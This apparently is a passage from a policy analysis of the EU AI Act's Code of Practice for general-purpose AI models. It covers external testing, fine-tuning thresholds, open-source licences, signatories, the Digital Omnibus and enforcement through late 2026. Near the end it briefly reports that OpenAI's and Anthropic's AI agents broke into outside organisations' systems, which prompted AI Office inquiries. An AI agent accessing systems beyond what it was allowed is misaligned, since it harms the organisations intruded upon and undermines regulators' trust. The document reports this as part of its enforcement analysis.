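The most contested safety measure was independent testing. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and other evaluators, although the Act did not provide for such audits. The third draft let providers choose their own evaluators and reject any who refused to protect confidential information. The duty would start only on 2 November 2025, because stakeholders doubted there were enough qualified evaluators.

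eco's first argument concerns the law. It says that Recital 114 of the Act allows external testing but does not require it. In the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the wording is that providers should evaluate their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". *Article 55*, the binding provision, requires evaluation "reflecting the state of the art" and does not specify who must carry it out.

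On this point, eco reads the Act correctly. Legislators who wanted outside testing in every case would probably not have written "or". The wording also fits CCIA Europe's claim that lawmakers considered and rejected mandatory third-party assessment, but does not prove it. Supporters of the measure can reply that "as appropriate" makes the choice depend on the risk, and that the state of the art may come to include independent testing. These arguments support requiring it in some cases, and the draft did exempt models similar to ones already judged safe.

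The drafters could still include the measure, because outside testing is a way of carrying out the evaluation that Article 55 already requires, and a provider that wants to test alone can decline to sign and show compliance by other means. But the Code makes outside testing the norm, although the Act also permits providers to test alone, and the AI Office is likely to have that norm in mind when it judges companies that have not signed. This is the most convincing of eco's examples of the Code going further than the Act.

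The practical argument for outside testing does not depend on the recital. Eight days before eco's paper, the think tank interface (2025) argued that stringent third-party assessments were vital to the integrity of companies' safety processes, to citizens' rights and to confidence in European AI. eco answered this line of argument by saying that providers have the expertise to test their own models and an interest in reducing the risks.

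Providers know their models best, but they may know less about, for example, biological weapons. Their interests are also mixed. A company suffers if its model causes a disaster, but most of the harm would fall on other people, and the company gains by releasing its model before a competitor does. Even if an internal team is careful, regulators have to trust results that the team's employer had a reason to want.

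eco's remaining worry was that access for outsiders would endanger trade secrets and the security of the models. The danger is real, because evaluators may need a version without safeguards or a view of the model's inner workings. The draft acknowledged this. It told providers to give the lowest level of access that allowed rigorous testing, and required evaluators to have adequate information security. eco mentions none of these protections.

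The final Code requires external evaluation in addition to the provider's own, with two exemptions. This requirement applies before release and again when the Model Report needs a full update, except where earlier results still hold.

The first exemption from outside testing is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed the Code's full assessment, and there must be no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the model is the provider's own. The new model must have no materially different way of causing harm, no higher scores on relevant benchmarks (apart from small gains that do not add to the risk), and no other known difference that would materially increase the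 risk. A cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, while a model that sets new records in hacking would need outside testing for cyberattacks, even if it was exempt for biological weapons.

The second exemption is for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It does not have to postpone the release until an evaluator is available. A provider must justify its use of any exemption in the Model Report.

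The final Code also requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. This access must cover the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, including their written reasoning where it exists. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

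## The final Code and the question of signing

Only providers of GPAI models have a reason to sign the Code, so companies first had to know whether they were providers. For ordinary internet companies, that depended mainly on how the Act treats fine-tuning.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

eco complained in March 2025 that neither the Act nor the draft Code specified how much fine-tuning turns the user of a model into a provider. Few companies develop models but many adapt them, so eco feared that the rules would reach far more businesses than lawmakers had expected. It wanted fine-tuning not to count as a substantial modification in general, or at least a clearer test from the Commission.

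On 18 July 2025, eight days after the final Code, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which include a test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The Commission agrees with eco that the Act leaves this open. In its view, the company becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of this is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

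Training a model with 70 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24. A firm that fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, roughly a thousand books, uses 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. It would have to train on more than five trillion tokens to become a provider.

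A company that does not know the original model's training computation and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. For the model in the example, the fixed threshold is 63 times lower than the proportional one, and the firm would reach it after training on about 80 billion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning stays far below that too, but a company doing heavier work is worse off if its supplier keeps the figure secret. The Code does not help such a company, because its Model Documentation Form gives the training computation to the authorities but not to downstream providers.

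For most models, a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on the full safety duties for the modified version and must notify the Commission.

eco therefore got most of what it had asked for. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are less categorical, because they call the threshold indicative, allow for changes to it and leave the binding interpretation to the Court of Justice. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) also points out that what counts as a significant change remains a case-by-case question. That matters most for safeguards, which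 a company can remove from a model with very little computation. Such a change could greatly increase the model's risks without coming anywhere near the threshold.

Under the guidelines, a company can also become a model's provider without fine-tuning it, a case eco had not raised. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution, and another company builds the model into a product it sells in the EU, that company counts as the provider.

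### What counts as open source

eco's second question concerned the term "fully open source model", which the third draft used in its safety section without a clear definition. It asked whether a model still qualified if a contract ruled out certain uses.

The guidelines explain that a licence is free and open-source under the Act only if anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. The developer may sell optional support, but if it offers the model only on its own website, it may not charge for access or show advertising there. Collecting users' personal data in return for access generally counts as payment too.

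The answer to eco's example depends on which uses the contract excludes. The licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may contain proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It could therefore probably ban weapons development but not competition with the developer. This rule is workable for companies, although what counts as "proportionate" is open to dispute.

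A qualifying provider is exempt from the two documentation duties and, if based outside the EU, need not appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, because an open licence may reveal little about the training data.

### What a signature changes

Signing the Code changes how a provider shows that it meets its duties under the Act and how the AI Office supervises the provider, but it does not change the duties themselves.

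| | Signatory | Provider that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the Code | Reports its own measures and explains why they suffice, for instance by comparing them with the Code |
| Supervision | AI Office concentrates on adherence to the Code | May face more requests for information and for access to its models |
| Fines | Commission may treat Code commitments as a mitigating factor | No such benefit |
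| First year, to August 2026 | AI Office assumed good faith if implementation was incomplete | No such assurance |

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gave greater predictability and less administrative work as the advantages of signing. These are good reasons to sign for a company that already does most of what the Code requires, since it would otherwise have to write its own justification for the same measures. The good-faith year offered less than it seemed to, because the Commission could not fine anyone during it.

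The Code is only a partial safe harbour. Following it creates no presumption of conformity, and the Commission can still investigate and fine signatories. Any reduction in the fine is discretionary. The Code also gives no protection under copyright, data protection or liability law.

The case against signing is that a signatory accepts particular methods, such as outside testing, where the Act leaves a choice. A provider that doesn't sign keeps that choice but will probably have to justify its measures against the Code's, because the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the two. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) had predicted that the Code could become a regulatory benchmark even if some companies refused it. Such a benchmark is still weaker than a legal duty, because a company may use other adequate measures instead.

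### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. An earlier version of the official list had 28 full signatories, while the latest version in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21:

- **North American companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
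- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

Eight names are no longer on the Commission's list of signatories, and one, AI Studio Delta, is new. The Commission gives no reasons with the list, but none of the eight was a leading model developer. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

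xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter. The guidelines allow this, but a company loses the benefits of the Code for any chapter it leaves out, so xAI must show in another way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

Before the first list of signatories appeared, Meta announced that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted by datenrecht.ch. eco made almost the same complaint about the third draft. Kaplan's quoted statement does not identify the measures, so it is difficult to check. The complaint is also much weaker if a company is free to decline, as Meta did.

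The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The prospect of lighter supervision and smaller fines does put pressure on companies to sign, but Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature show that large American developers could decline all or part of the Code.

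### Bitkom's reaction and eco's silence on signing

On the day the final Code came out, Bitkom (2025), another German digital association, called it a chance to create legal certainty. Bitkom found the Code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the text of the Act. It welcomed the safety chapter's greater focus on results, which leaves providers freer to choose their methods. It also approved of how the Code treats third-party data, but went too far in suggesting that providers were generally not responsible for such data, since copyright law still applies.

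Bitkom mainly criticized the requirement that providers of the most capable models search open-endedly for conceivable risks. It argued that fundamental-rights and societal risks are vaguely defined and that there are often no established methods for assessing them. The final Code widened the part of the draft that eco had praised for being narrow, so one might have expected eco to object as well. Bitkom also complained about new paperwork, such as documenting complaints from rightsholders. It did not advise companies on whether to sign.

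The eco Association is not known to have given advice on signing the final Code or published a detailed assessment of it. The joint appeal that eco publicised in May 2025 described the Code as potentially useful, but the Code was still a draft at the time.

On 31 July 2025, the day before the AI Office was due to list the signatories, eco published a statement to mark the Act's first anniversary. Oliver Süme, eco's board chair, said that "the suspension of individual requirements should therefore also be openly discussed". The statement does not mention the Code. It cites an eco survey in which 41% of IT decision-makers named the unclear legal situation as the biggest obstacle to using AI, ahead of security concerns at 40%.

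Süme also complained that there were "no clear guidelines", 13 days after the Commission published its guidelines on GPAI models. He may have been thinking of other parts of the Act, because the statement calls for standards on matters such as staff training and conformity assessment. These concern companies that sell or use AI systems more than those that develop models.

eco's core demands on AI policy, dated 2 September 2025, do not mention the Code either. In them, eco asked that standards be ready before the corresponding parts of the Act take effect, and that lawmakers evaluate the Act before adding further AI rules. None of this supports a conclusion about whether eco wanted providers to sign. A company could want parts of the Act suspended and still find the Code the easiest way to comply in the meantime.

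### The Digital Omnibus

eco made its most direct request for a delay on 2 March 2026, in eco's *Position Paper On the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026). The Commission had proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until standards and guidance were available. eco wanted the postponement to cover GPAI models too. It also called for transition periods of up to 24 months instead of the proposed six or twelve, and wanted these longer periods to apply to models as well.

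eco argued that many models can run both independently and inside high-risk systems, so different timetables would create uncertainty and discourage investment. This makes some sense for a company that develops both models and systems. But the duties for new GPAI models had already applied for seven months, so a delay would have meant suspending them or postponing their enforcement. The missing standards were also a weaker argument for delay for models than for systems, because model providers already had the Code and the guidelines. eco's paper doesn't discuss either of these points.

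Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, and it entered into force on 27 July. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the deadline for most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027. The AI Office's powers over GPAI models still took effect on 2 August 2026, so eco did not get the delay it wanted for models.

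The eco Association got more of what it wanted on supervision. Its paper had supported a stronger central role for the AI Office. The final law makes the AI Office the sole overseer of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information from providers, evaluate their models, and order them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its capacity to use these powers is modest. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, days before the powers took effect, that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

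The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, monitor their use after release and give access to external evaluators. The question about external evaluators concerns the measure to which eco had objected most convincingly. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a training summary. Fewer companies than that have signed the Code, so some recipients cannot be signatories.

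In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler draws on his work representing model providers. He infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Legally, a provider that has not signed must comply with the Act but not with the chapters. Mätzler's phrase is a lawyer's summary rather than the wording of a decision, but if it is accurate, the Code has become more of a general standard than its voluntary status implies, as eco and other critics feared.

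Signing the Code has not spared companies from formal questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. The Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

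In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full and to build the capacity to check what providers report about themselves. No fine or recall of a GPAI model under the Act was publicly known by early December 2026.
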